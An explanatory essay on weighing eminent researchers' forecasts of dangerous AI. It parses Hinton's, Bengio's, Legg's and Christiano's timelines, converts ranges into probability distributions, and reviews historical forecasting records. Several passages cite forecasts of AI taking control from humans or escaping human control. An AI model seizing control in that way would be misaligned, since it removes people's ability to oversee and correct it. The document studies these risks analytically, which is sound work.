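# How much weight to give individual eminent researchers' timelines for dangerous AI

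## The question and the ideas it needs

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or cause a stated harm. Several of the scientists who built the field now give such forecasts in interviews, lectures and meetings with governments. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, spoke with European heads of government about AI in November 2026, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, expects AI with the full range of human mental abilities within two to three years.

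Non-specialists who hear such a statement have to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose one of them puts the chance of dangerous AI by 2035 at 20%, where "dangerous" means able to harm a whole society or to escape human control, and then hears a laureate put it at 50%. The listener can stay at 20%, move to 50% or settle somewhere in between, and needs a reason for the choice.

The most eminent experts disagree, so following "the experts" does not settle the question. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's counterpart to the Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. LeCun is now the only one of the three without deep concern about AI's risks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Bengio warns of "huge dangers" in CBS News' *"We're racing towards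 huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, which also calls him the most cited scientist alive. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is "a science-fiction term".

Disagreement among eminent researchers is no reason to ignore them all. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of engineers expect to explode and 70% do not. No sensible person would board it on the ground that the engineers had reached no consensus. This is a good argument for caution, but it does not give the passenger a probability. For that, the passenger would have to know how good each engineer's judgement has been.

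### Timelines as probabilities

Nobody knows when a future technology will arrive, so a timeline is best given as a probability for each year, such as 3% for 2028 and 5% for 2029, with some probability left over for "never". Adding the probabilities for every year up to and including a given year gives the chance that the event will have happened by the end of that year. The full set of probabilities is called a probability distribution.

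The median is the date by which the running total reaches 50%. A forecaster whose median is 2033 thinks the event is as likely to happen by 2033 as not. A forecaster who puts more than half the probability on "never" has no median date. A 90% interval is a range of dates that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true date, usually with a 5% chance of it falling before the range and 5% after.

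Public statements rarely come in this form. In mid-2023, for example, Hinton forecast that AI would surpass people in "5 to 20 years", shortening an earlier estimate of 30 to 50 years, according to Analytics India Magazine. The new range runs from mid-2028 to mid-2043 and has no probability attached. A listener might take it as a 90% interval, or as a looser range with only an even chance of containing the date, and the two readings have very different consequences. For both readings, the figures below assume a median of ten years, which is twice the lower end and half the upper one, and a lognormal distribution, a standard curve for waiting times with a long tail of late dates.

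| AI surpasses people by | "5 to 20 years" read as a 90% interval | The same words read as a 50% interval |
|---|---|---|
| mid-2026 | under 1% | 12% |
| mid-2028 | 5% | 25% |
| mid-2033 | 50% | 50% |
| mid-2043 | 95% | 75% |
| mid-2053 | over 99% | 86% |

For a government planning for 2028, the choice of reading determines whether the chance is one in twenty or one in four. Hinton may have meant neither, since Analytics India Magazine also quotes him as giving a probability of 0.5 that AI becomes smarter than people in the next 20 years. That puts his median near the far end of the range, whereas the 90% reading implies he was almost certain it would happen by then.

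### Telling a good forecaster from a bad one

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which a weather forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. For intervals, the equivalent measure is the hit rate, the share of a forecaster's intervals that turned out to contain the true value. If someone gives twenty 90% intervals, about eighteen should contain the true value. If only eleven do, the hit rate is 55% and the intervals were too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision.

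Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A person who answered "between 1 and 500 years" to every question about technology would almost always be right, but the answers would help nobody. A listener wants intervals as narrow as the forecaster's knowledge justifies, but no narrower.

Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster will miss with one 90% interval in ten on average, so a single miss proves little. A single hit proves less, since a forecaster whose true hit rate is 50% will also score one half the time. Ten intervals are better evidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster has only about a 7% chance of seven or fewer containing the true value. Hardly any eminent scientists have published ten intervals on any subject, let alone on AI.

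A base rate is how often, or how fast, similar things have happened before, and it gives a forecaster a starting point. To estimate how long AI will take to raise productivity, for example, one might start with electricity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The report suggests adjusting that figure downwards because software spreads faster than machinery. ChatGPT, for instance, had 100 million users two months after its launch. The method's weak point is the choice of comparison. Electricity is only one case, and a forecaster who chose the smartphone instead would start from a much shorter delay.

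Superforecasters are people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that are settled within a year or so. Unlike eminent AI researchers, they have a measured forecasting record, but they often know little about AI.

Weight is the share, from 0 to 1, that one forecast gets in an average of several. If the listener is at 20% and the laureate is at 50%, and the listener gives the laureate a weight of 0.25 and keeps 0.75, the result is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 50%, or 27.5%. A weight of 0 leaves the listener at 20%, and a weight of 1 means adopting the laureate's 50%. Choosing the weight is the same as deciding how far to move, provided that both percentages refer to the same event.

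### Possibility, date and harm

A single sentence about dangerous AI can make claims about whether something is possible, when it will happen and how likely it is to do harm. Journalists compress these claims further. Before the Dublin summit, Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, told Danish readers in a headline about Hinton that AI would kill us in three years. In Turkey, Kalaycı (2026), in *Yapay Zeka Kontrolü Üç Yılda Kaybedilebilir*, covered the same summit under a headline that control over AI could be lost in three years. Both headlines give three years, but people can lose control of a system without dying of it, and "will" is a much stronger word than "could".

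An example shows why these claims need to be separated. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that AI more capable than people is possible at all with anything like present methods, a 60% chance that it arrives by 2033 if it is possible, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. The chance of a catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2033 is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1, or just under 5%. A listener who remembers only "by 2033" and "catastrophe" will think the risk is far higher. The chance of catastrophe if the AI arrives is also the figure that could vary the most, since reasonable people differ about it by a factor of ten or more, while halving the 60% would only halve the answer.

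Some published figures already combine the chance that dangerous AI arrives with the chance that it causes harm. Benčić (2026), in *Čuveni nobelovac*, reported that Hinton told the BBC a 10% risk of human extinction within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate. Multiplying that figure by a separate chance of arrival would count the uncertainty about arrival twice.

The reasons for trusting an expert are stronger for some of the three claims than for others. A pioneer's knowledge bears directly on the claim about possibility. Hinton spent decades on neural networks while researchers in an older tradition held that such networks could not reason without built-in logic. He now calls those researchers "utterly wrong" in PPC Land's *ai pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*, and today's systems support his view. He was right about what a method could do when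 most of his colleagues disagreed, and that is real evidence of good judgement about what it can do next.

It is weaker evidence about dates. Hinton told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*), so by his own account he misjudged the speed of a technology he had otherwise judged correctly. The pace of AI depends on investment, the supply of chips and the work of thousands of other people, and a specialist in one kind of algorithm may not follow any of these closely. 80,000 Hours argues on similar grounds that forecasting AI progress takes a different skill from doing AI research. But researchers inside the leading companies see new systems months before anyone else, which helps them forecast the next year or two but helps much less with the next twenty.

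Knowledge of neural networks helps least with the question of harm. Whether a very capable system does damage depends on how its makers train and restrict it, who gets hold of it, and what governments do. Hinton puts the chance that AI takes control from humans at 10 to 20% and calls this "just a wild guess", according to PPC Land. His dispute with LeCun is largely about harm and pace. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually in one field after another, which in his view rules out the sudden appearance of a system that could dominate people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Both men know the technology as well as anyone, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from a difference in technical knowledge.

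### Why nobody can simply look up the record

Listeners cannot easily judge these timelines in the usual ways, by waiting to see what happens or checking how the speaker's last forecast did. The interval in the mid-2023 example does not open until mid-2028. As of December 2026, that forecast could not yet have come true, and it could have failed only if AI had already surpassed people.

Even that would be hard to establish, since forecasters define the event differently. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and related terms, which usually refer to AI that is as generally capable as people. One requires a system that can do most economically valuable work, another a system that matches the best human professionals at virtually every mental task, and a third an economic upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The choice of definition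 matters a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task came 69 years before the median date for the full automation of labour, even though, as 80,000 Hours points out, occupations are just bundles of tasks.

Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. For dangerous AI, the earliest stage can be the important one, because a system could do serious harm through cyberattacks or biology before it is widely used or meets any definition of general intelligence.

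Nobody has ever forecast the arrival of human-level AI and been scored on the result, so no one, including distinguished researchers and superforecasters, has a track record on this exact question. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament on risks to human survival in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of organised debate. They conclude that skill at short-term questions may not carry over. It may carry over in part, since the disagreement is compatible with either group being right.

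Forecasts of harm are also hard to judge afterwards, because a warning can lead governments or companies to take precautions that prevent the harm. The warning will then look mistaken even though it was accurate when given.

The remaining evidence is indirect and covers how well eminent scientists have predicted other technologies, how wide people's intervals should have been on questions that have since been answered, and how earlier predictions about AI have turned out. Used in that order, it gives a procedure for weighing any single statement.

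1. Establish what the researcher forecast: which event, by when, and with what probability.
2. Check how famous scientists' forecasts about technology have turned out, and whether eminence goes with accuracy.
3. Widen the stated interval to correct for overprecision.
4. Check how forecasts about AI in particular have turned out so far.
5. Allow for changes of mind, for the speaker's interests, and for sources that several experts share.
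6. Find base rates and group forecasts for the same event.
7. Give each forecast a weight and average them.

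## Finding out what a researcher has forecast

The public usually hears an eminent researcher's forecast through a journalist, a campaign group or a colleague, any of whom may alter it. Six questions help a listener recover the original. The first is what the researcher expects to happen by the given date, because the date means little without that information.

1. Which event did the speaker have in mind? AI that matches people, AI that surpasses people, a loss of human control and mass deaths are four different events.
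2. What range of dates did the speaker give, and does it have both ends? "Within ten years" has only one.
3. What probability, if any, did the speaker attach to the range?
4. When did the speaker say it? "Within ten years" runs to 2033 for someone speaking in 2023 and to 2036 for the same person in 2026.
5. What were the exact words, including any doubts and conditions?
6. Was this the speaker's own estimate, or was the speaker repeating someone else's?

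In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), Bengio asked other experts for the probability that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost a midsize company can afford, assuming no relevant change in regulation. He defined "superhuman" as outperforming humans on "a vast array of tasks". His question specifies the ability, deadline, cost and regulatory conditions, whereas answers given in interviews rarely specify more than the deadline.

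### Hinton's "five to 20 years"

In early May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton posted a forecast on Twitter of when AI would overtake human intelligence. The Next Web's *When will AGI arrive?* (2023) quotes the post: "I now predict five to 20 years but without much confidence". Hinton added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people, and that nobody really knows. He did not further define overtaking human intelligence, and he gave no probability.

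Two interviews from the same period help show what Hinton meant. In the *Spectator*, Lazarus quoted him giving the same range as something "many people think". In a *Guardian* interview that Technology Times reposted, he gave it as his own view of when the "crunch time" would come, but said he would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years, which is a much wider spread than the range alone suggests.

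Reports of Hinton's forecast soon left out his doubts. Improve the News' *Geoffrey Hinton*, an entry in a database of public claims, dates the forecast to 3 May 2023 and quotes only "5 to 20 years". PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, lists it as "2028 to 2053" on its page *Timelines to AGI*. The entry appears directly below a range from Bengio that has a 90% probability attached, so readers may well assume the same probability applies to Hinton's. The end date is also wrong, because twenty years from 2023 is 2043. The date 2053 may come from the lower end of Hinton's older estimate of 30 to 50 years.

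Hinton later gave a probability for the same range of five to 20 years, but for a different event. In May 2024 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that his guess was "between five and 20 years from now", with "a probability of half", for people having to confront an AI that tries to take over. The Namibian's *We'll need universal basic income* reprinted the BBC's report. His 2023 post was about AI overtaking people, and its range started and ended a year earlier than the 2024 range, which runs from 2029 to 2044. The "half" therefore does not apply to the 2023 forecast.

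### Bengio's 90% and 95%

In 2023 Bengio also gave a range of 5 to 20 years, which other people cite sometimes as a 90% interval and sometimes as a 95% one. Both figures come from his own website. In the June post, he gave the range as his 95% confidence interval for "superhuman intelligence". *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, dated 12 August, gives the same range "with 90% confidence" for human-level AI. Either citation is correct if it names the matching level of AI.

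Between the two posts, Bengio testified to the United States Senate. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), he put human-level AI "within a few years to a couple of decades" and gave no probability. He defined it as AI comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks. In December 2023 he used the range again for a third event, losing control of AI. Improve the News' *Yoshua Bengio* quotes his timeline for it as "five years at least, maybe 20".

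These views are compatible. Bengio argues in the August post that human-level AI would become superhuman almost automatically, because computers can copy and share what they learn far faster than people can. Loss of control could then follow quickly. But within six months he gave the same range for three events and with two different probabilities, so its ends are probably rounded impressions rather than precise calculations. Bengio's descriptions of his earlier view are just as loose. In June he remembered it as 20 to 100 years, in July as a few decades to a century, and in August as decades to centuries.

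Bengio also told the senators that Hinton and LeCun shared his timeframe, so a writer who cites the testimony for LeCun's timeline is citing Bengio's account of it. According to the testimony, Hinton thought researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought AI still lacked parts of reasoning.

### Hinton's statements in the autumn of 2026

Reports about Hinton between September and November 2026 contained at least six figures. Only two of them were his own.

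| Figure | Event | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Perhaps 10 years, or less | AI becomes smarter than people | Hinton |
| One to two years | Time runs out for preparing regulation | Hinton |
| Over 10% within 10 years | AI kills everyone | Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic |
| 18 months | AI becomes smarter than people | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as Hinton recalled it |
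| Three years | High risk of an AI takeover | Christiano |
| Six to 12 months | "Meaningful risks" | Christiano |

Hinton called Coxon's 10% not unreasonable in a second *Newsnight* interview, on 9 September. Benčić reported it in mid-October, so a reader could easily take it for a new statement. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese account based on Business Insider's report, Hinton added that 1% would be silly, but that nobody knows how to make such an estimate. He was giving a qualified endorsement of someone else's number. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) put Hinton's name in the headline and the researcher's warning beneath it.

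In the same interview Hinton said his forecast had shortened from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20 years, and then to perhaps 10 years or less. His 2023 post put the low end of the middle range at five years, not 10. These figures more likely refer to the time until AI becomes smarter than people, which is what Hinton's "30 to 50 years" originally forecast, than to the time until a catastrophe, as 凤凰网 presents them. In November, Sanganee also quoted him as saying that AI would get smarter than people, "maybe" within 10 years. The new forecast runs to about 2036 and gives no earliest date or probability.

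Hinton's shorter figures are deadlines for governments to prepare. Fourlis (2026) reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that, after a closed meeting at the US Capitol on 16 September, Hinton said there was perhaps one year left to set limits on AI. In a podcast interview on 6 October he gave one or two years for preparing rules and safety tests, assuming that models keep improving quickly and begin to help build their successors. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) covered that interview under the headline that humanity may have only a year or two left to prepare. These deadlines can fall long before dangerous AI arrives, because governments take years to write rules and build the bodies that enforce them. Bengio told the Senate in 2023 that regulators would probably need more than five years.

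Hinton also campaigns on AI. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he answered an attack on his predictions by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Signing such a letter is evidence of how worried a researcher is, but it doesn't give a date for dangerous AI.

The three-year figure is Christiano's. He helped develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping AI under human control. He spoke with Hinton at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the week before the Dublin summit. Field quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risks within six to 12 months. Field quotes no date from Hinton. Field's headline accurately attributes the three-year alarm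 to the Hinton Lectures, but a hurried reader is likely to think Hinton gave the figure.

Before the summit on 13 November, Hinton said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than people within 10 years, and then was frightened to hear Christiano say it might happen in the next 18 months. Sanganee printed that remark in full, but the headline above it, about AI killing us in three years, changed the speaker, the event and the degree of certainty. Sanganee took the story from the *Telegraph*, whose web address for it has "could kill" where the Danish headline has "will kill".

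Other headlines about the summit made different claims. Kalaycı's, about losing control, stays close to Christiano's words. *'Godfather of AI' warns humanity could be 'toast'* (Burne, 2026) made the warning conditional on people failing to control AI and gave no date in the headline. A week later, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) introduced a different event, an accident. Someone who read only the headlines could have taken any of four forecasts from them.

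Hinton repeated the 18-month figure, which is some evidence that he takes it seriously. But he did not adopt it, so a listener should judge it by Christiano's record and not count it as a second forecast from Hinton.

Hinton's forecasts about particular abilities also need to be kept separate. In June 2026 he predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade and might match Einstein within 20 years, according to Fortune (2026). The second date is later than his "10 years or less" for AI smarter than people, so the two forecasts are consistent only if "smarter than people" means smarter than most people. He has not said whether he means most people or everyone.

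### The latest statements of five other researchers

Bengio's most recent dated statement is in a joint paper of 28 September 2026 with more than 20 authors, including Hinton and the chief scientist of OpenAI. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A joint paper contains what all its authors were willing to sign, so this is weaker evidence of Bengio's own view than his 2023 posts.

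Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 since 2011, according to *'Pipe Dreams' … the future of work*. His latest figure is in Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). "Minimal AGI" is his term for AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. The Next Web reported that Hassabis said in May 2023 that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", and his October 2026 forecast falls within that range.

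| Researcher | Date of statement | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | September 2026 | AI carries out months-long AI research projects | By mid-2028, a tentative joint extrapolation (Stan) |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has the full range of human mental abilities | Within two to three years, no probability (Kanchwala) |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028, provisional (Digg) |
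| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | November 2026 | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity | Possible, no date (Kennedy) |
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | AI dominates humanity | Dismissed as science fiction, no date (박) |

Only Legg's entry has an event, a date and a probability, and it is the only one anyone can check soon, at the start of 2028. Amodei's and LeCun's claims are about harm, so their entries don't cover when AI will match people. Legg and Hassabis, who work at the same company, seem to disagree by a year or more, but Legg's event is easier to reach.

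### Turning a range into a distribution

The lognormal distribution suits a waiting time because it never produces a negative one, and because taking half as long as expected is as likely as taking twice as long. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the median for "5 to 20 years" is the square root of 5 × 20, or 10 years.

The more probability the speaker attaches to the range, the smaller the spread, σ (sigma). On the logarithmic scale, the distance from the median to either end is ln 2, or 0.693. A 90% interval on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so σ = 0.693 / 1.645 = 0.42. A 95% interval extends 1.960 standard deviations, which gives 0.35, and a 50% interval extends 0.674, which gives 1.03.

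The chance of arrival within t years is then Φ(ln(t/10) / σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations. Counting from mid-2023, the end of 2026 is 3.5 years away and the end of 2030 is 7.5. With σ at 0.42, the chance of arrival is 0.6% by the end of 2026 and 24.7% by the end of 2030.

If AI has not surpassed people by the end of 2026, the 0.6% no longer applies and the remaining 99.4% must be scaled up to 100%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 becomes (24.7 − 0.6) / 99.4, or about 24%. By the same calculation, the chance of arrival after 2049 is about 1%.

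| "5 to 20 years" read as | σ | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | After 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 95% interval | 0.35 | 4% | 21% | 0.3% |
| a 90% interval | 0.42 | 7% | 24% | 1% |
| a 50% interval | 1.03 | 15% | 28% | 20% |

All three rows assume no arrival by the end of 2026. The choice between Bengio's 90% and 95% barely matters. The choice between 90% and 50% makes little difference for 2030, but it changes the chance of a very late arrival by a factor of about 20. That would matter to a government deciding whether to fund a 30-year research programme, but not to one writing rules for the next four years.

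Hinton's own words fit the 50% reading better. He would not rule out a year or two, and the chance of arrival within two years is 6% on the 50% reading but about 1 in 15,000 on the 90% reading. He would not rule out 100 years either, and the chance of a wait that long is just over 1% on the 50% reading but about 1 in 40 million on the 90% reading. The 90% reading applies to Bengio's forecast, because he stated that probability himself. These figures do not include any widening for overprecision.

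The calculation also gives no probability to "never", although Hinton allowed that he might be totally wrong. Putting 10% on "never" lowers the 2030 figure under the 90% reading from 24% to 22%. The choice of curve matters more. A normal distribution on the years themselves, with the same 90% interval, has its median at 12.5 years and gives only about 11.5% for 2030.

The assumption that AI has not yet surpassed people is safer for some forecast events than for others. PauseAI already describes AI as superhuman in some ways, and Bengio's threshold of outperforming people on "a vast array of tasks" is loose enough that someone could argue current systems meet it. It is harder to argue that Legg's and Hassabis's events have already happened, since each requires AI to cover the whole range of human abilities.

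## How famous scientists' technology forecasts turned out

Most of the date ranges that researchers have given for AI end years from now. But scientists have been forecasting technology for well over a century, and many of their deadlines have passed. The forecasts people remember are mostly wrong ones, including several about flight and nuclear energy.

### Flight and the atom

The physicist Lord Kelvin often appears on lists of experts who got the future wrong. One such list, Purdue University's *The Future of Information Technology*, quotes him as declaring heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. Those exact words are hard to trace, but they match his opinion. In 1896 he declined to join Britain's Aeronautical Society and wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any form of air travel except ballooning.

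Simon Newcomb, the leading American astronomer of the time, argued in a 1901 magazine article that a flying machine would need a new metal or a new force to carry even one man. A machine's weight grows with the cube of its size but its wing area grows only with the square, so larger machines are harder to keep in the air. The rule is sound, but it shows only that some size is too big, and Newcomb put that limit far too low. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903.

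Wilbur Wright's forecast was also poor, though unlike Kelvin he was wrong only about the date. In 1901, after a disappointing season with gliders, he told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903, so his estimate was too long by a factor of more than twenty, even though he was predicting the outcome of his own project and knew as much about flight as anyone alive. We know of the remark because Wilbur admitted to it in a 1908 speech, in which he said he had avoided predictions ever since.

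Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up a nucleus and releases further neutrons that break up others. He applied for a patent in 1934, before anyone knew of an element that would behave this way. Physicists ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. Rutherford was right that the methods he knew, which involved firing particles at atoms, used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly assumed that no other methods were possible.

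Enrico Fermi, who led the Chicago work, had also thought a uranium chain reaction unlikely. By Szilard's later account, Fermi called it a "remote possibility" in 1939, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, asks in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* whether Fermi's 10% estimate was reasonable given what he knew. The argument that it was reasonable is that every route to a nuclear weapon may depend on uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Even the Chicago reactor, which used natural uranium, ran on the small amount of uranium-235 in it. Had the Earth contained much less, the bomb might have been out of reach. On this view, Fermi was right to think the odds were poor, and the Earth happened to have enough uranium-235.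 Yudkowsky can't say, though, why the figure should have been 10% and not 2% or 50%. He puts Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age in the same class. Kelvin's careful calculation of tens of millions of years was wrong because nobody had yet discovered the physics that makes the Sun shine, whereas no undiscovered physics excuses his dismissal of flight.

A single event cannot show that a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance was wrong, because things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. It does favour a rival who said 50%, by five to one. A listener who had thought the two equally likely to be the better judge should now put the rival's chance at five in six, which is a substantial change but still leaves a one-in-six chance that the first forecaster is the better judge.

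### The founders of AI and Gordon Moore

Unlike Kelvin, the first generation of AI researchers expected advances too soon. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the forecast. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which had not happened by 1985. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

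Skeptics in the 1960s did no better. A reader pointed out in a reply to Yudkowsky that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked chess computers in 1965 and lost to one in 1967.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on the most economical chip would keep doubling every year for ten years, from about 60 to 65,000 in 1975. He was close to right. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that for decades.

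Simon and Moore both worked on computers and made forecasts ten or twenty years ahead. Moore extended a trend that engineers had already measured for several years, while Simon predicted what machines would be able to do, for which no such measurements existed. The abilities Simon expected from faster chips did not arrive on schedule, even though the chips did. Anyone who forecasts AI today from the growth of computing power also has to infer what machines will be able to do with that power.

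### Why a list of errors has no failure rate

These cases don't show that experts are usually wrong, because nobody picked them at random. People collect Kelvin's remark because it failed. If scientists made 1,000 forecasts about technology and only 20 failed, all memorably, a book of famous errors would contain those 20. It would contain the same 20 if another 880 had failed in ways too dull to remember, so the book would show only that at least 20 forecasts failed.

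Citing Szilard's chain reaction and Moore's doubling as evidence that experts see far ahead is as selective as listing only failed forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019) observed in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that those who believe in long-range forecasting list the forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list the ones that failed badly.

An article in Quartz on famous wrong predictions concludes that experts tend to be right about the direction of change and wrong about its pace, form and consequences. That may be true, but a list of wrong predictions can't establish it, because it leaves out forecasts that got the pace right.

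The lists also contain errors. Purdue University's quotes Charles Duell, a commissioner of the US Patent Office, as saying in 1989 that everything that can be invented has been invented. Duell held the post around 1900, and there is no good evidence that he ever said it. Examples can also lose their context. The reader who reminded Yudkowsky of Dreyfus also cited Mortimer Taube, who argued in 1960 that machines could not play chess. A second reader pointed out that by playing chess Taube meant having something like a human player's experience of the board, not choosing good moves, so Deep Blue's victory does not refute his claim.

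### Clarke's law

In 1962, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned the famous errors into a rule. As worded in Deeshaa's *Technological Predictions* (2024), a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is "almost certainly right", and one who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". If the rule were reliable, it would be very useful for weighing Hinton against LeCun.

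Kelvin was 72 when he declined to join the Aeronautical Society, and Newcomb and Rutherford were 66 and 62 when they made their forecasts, so all three fit Clarke's rule about elderly scientists. But Clarke had Newcomb and Rutherford in mind when he wrote the rule, so their cases can't be used to test it. The first half of the rule, that such a scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, is also very hard to refute, because a prediction with no date could still come true later.

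A fairer test needs forecasts that were not chosen because they failed. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Predictions of no change and predictions of change did not differ significantly in accuracy. This tests Clarke's claim only indirectly, because Wise did not sort the forecasters by age or look only at claims of impossibility. Still, if doubt were as bad a sign as Clarke thought, the comparison should have shown some sign of it.

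*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that events predicted by experts came about more often than those predicted by any other method, though not necessarily on time. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, predicted dates most accurately. This gives some general reason to believe Hinton when he says that machines can surpass people, but it doesn't support his timeline of "within 10 years".

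### Three novelists, scored

The best-known attempt to score predictions from a group not selected for accuracy concerns novelists. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that people who predict the distant future have a poor record. In 2022 Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to check the record of Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories and not for successful forecasts. That removes most of the selection for accuracy, though perhaps not all, since a novelist whose imagined futures soon looked silly might have been forgotten.

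Arb searched about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and none of their fiction, for predictions. Its scorers gave each prediction 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no trend behind it). Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead and leaves ambiguous ones out of the success rate. The last two columns below show the rate if ambiguous predictions count as wrong or as right.

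| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Rate without the ambiguous | Ambiguous count as wrong | Ambiguous count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Asimov's rate changes by 21 percentage points depending on how 14 predictions are counted, which is more than the gap between him and Heinlein under any of the three counting rules. The three writers differ much more clearly on difficult predictions. Among those rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

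Karnofsky called this record "fine" and was most impressed by Asimov. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Leech (2022) was less positive in the project's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, and judged the three neither great nor terrible. The NESS (2019), a sceptics' society in New England, reviewed Asimov's forecasts and concluded that he extended existing trends well but was no better than anyone else at foreseeing changes of course.

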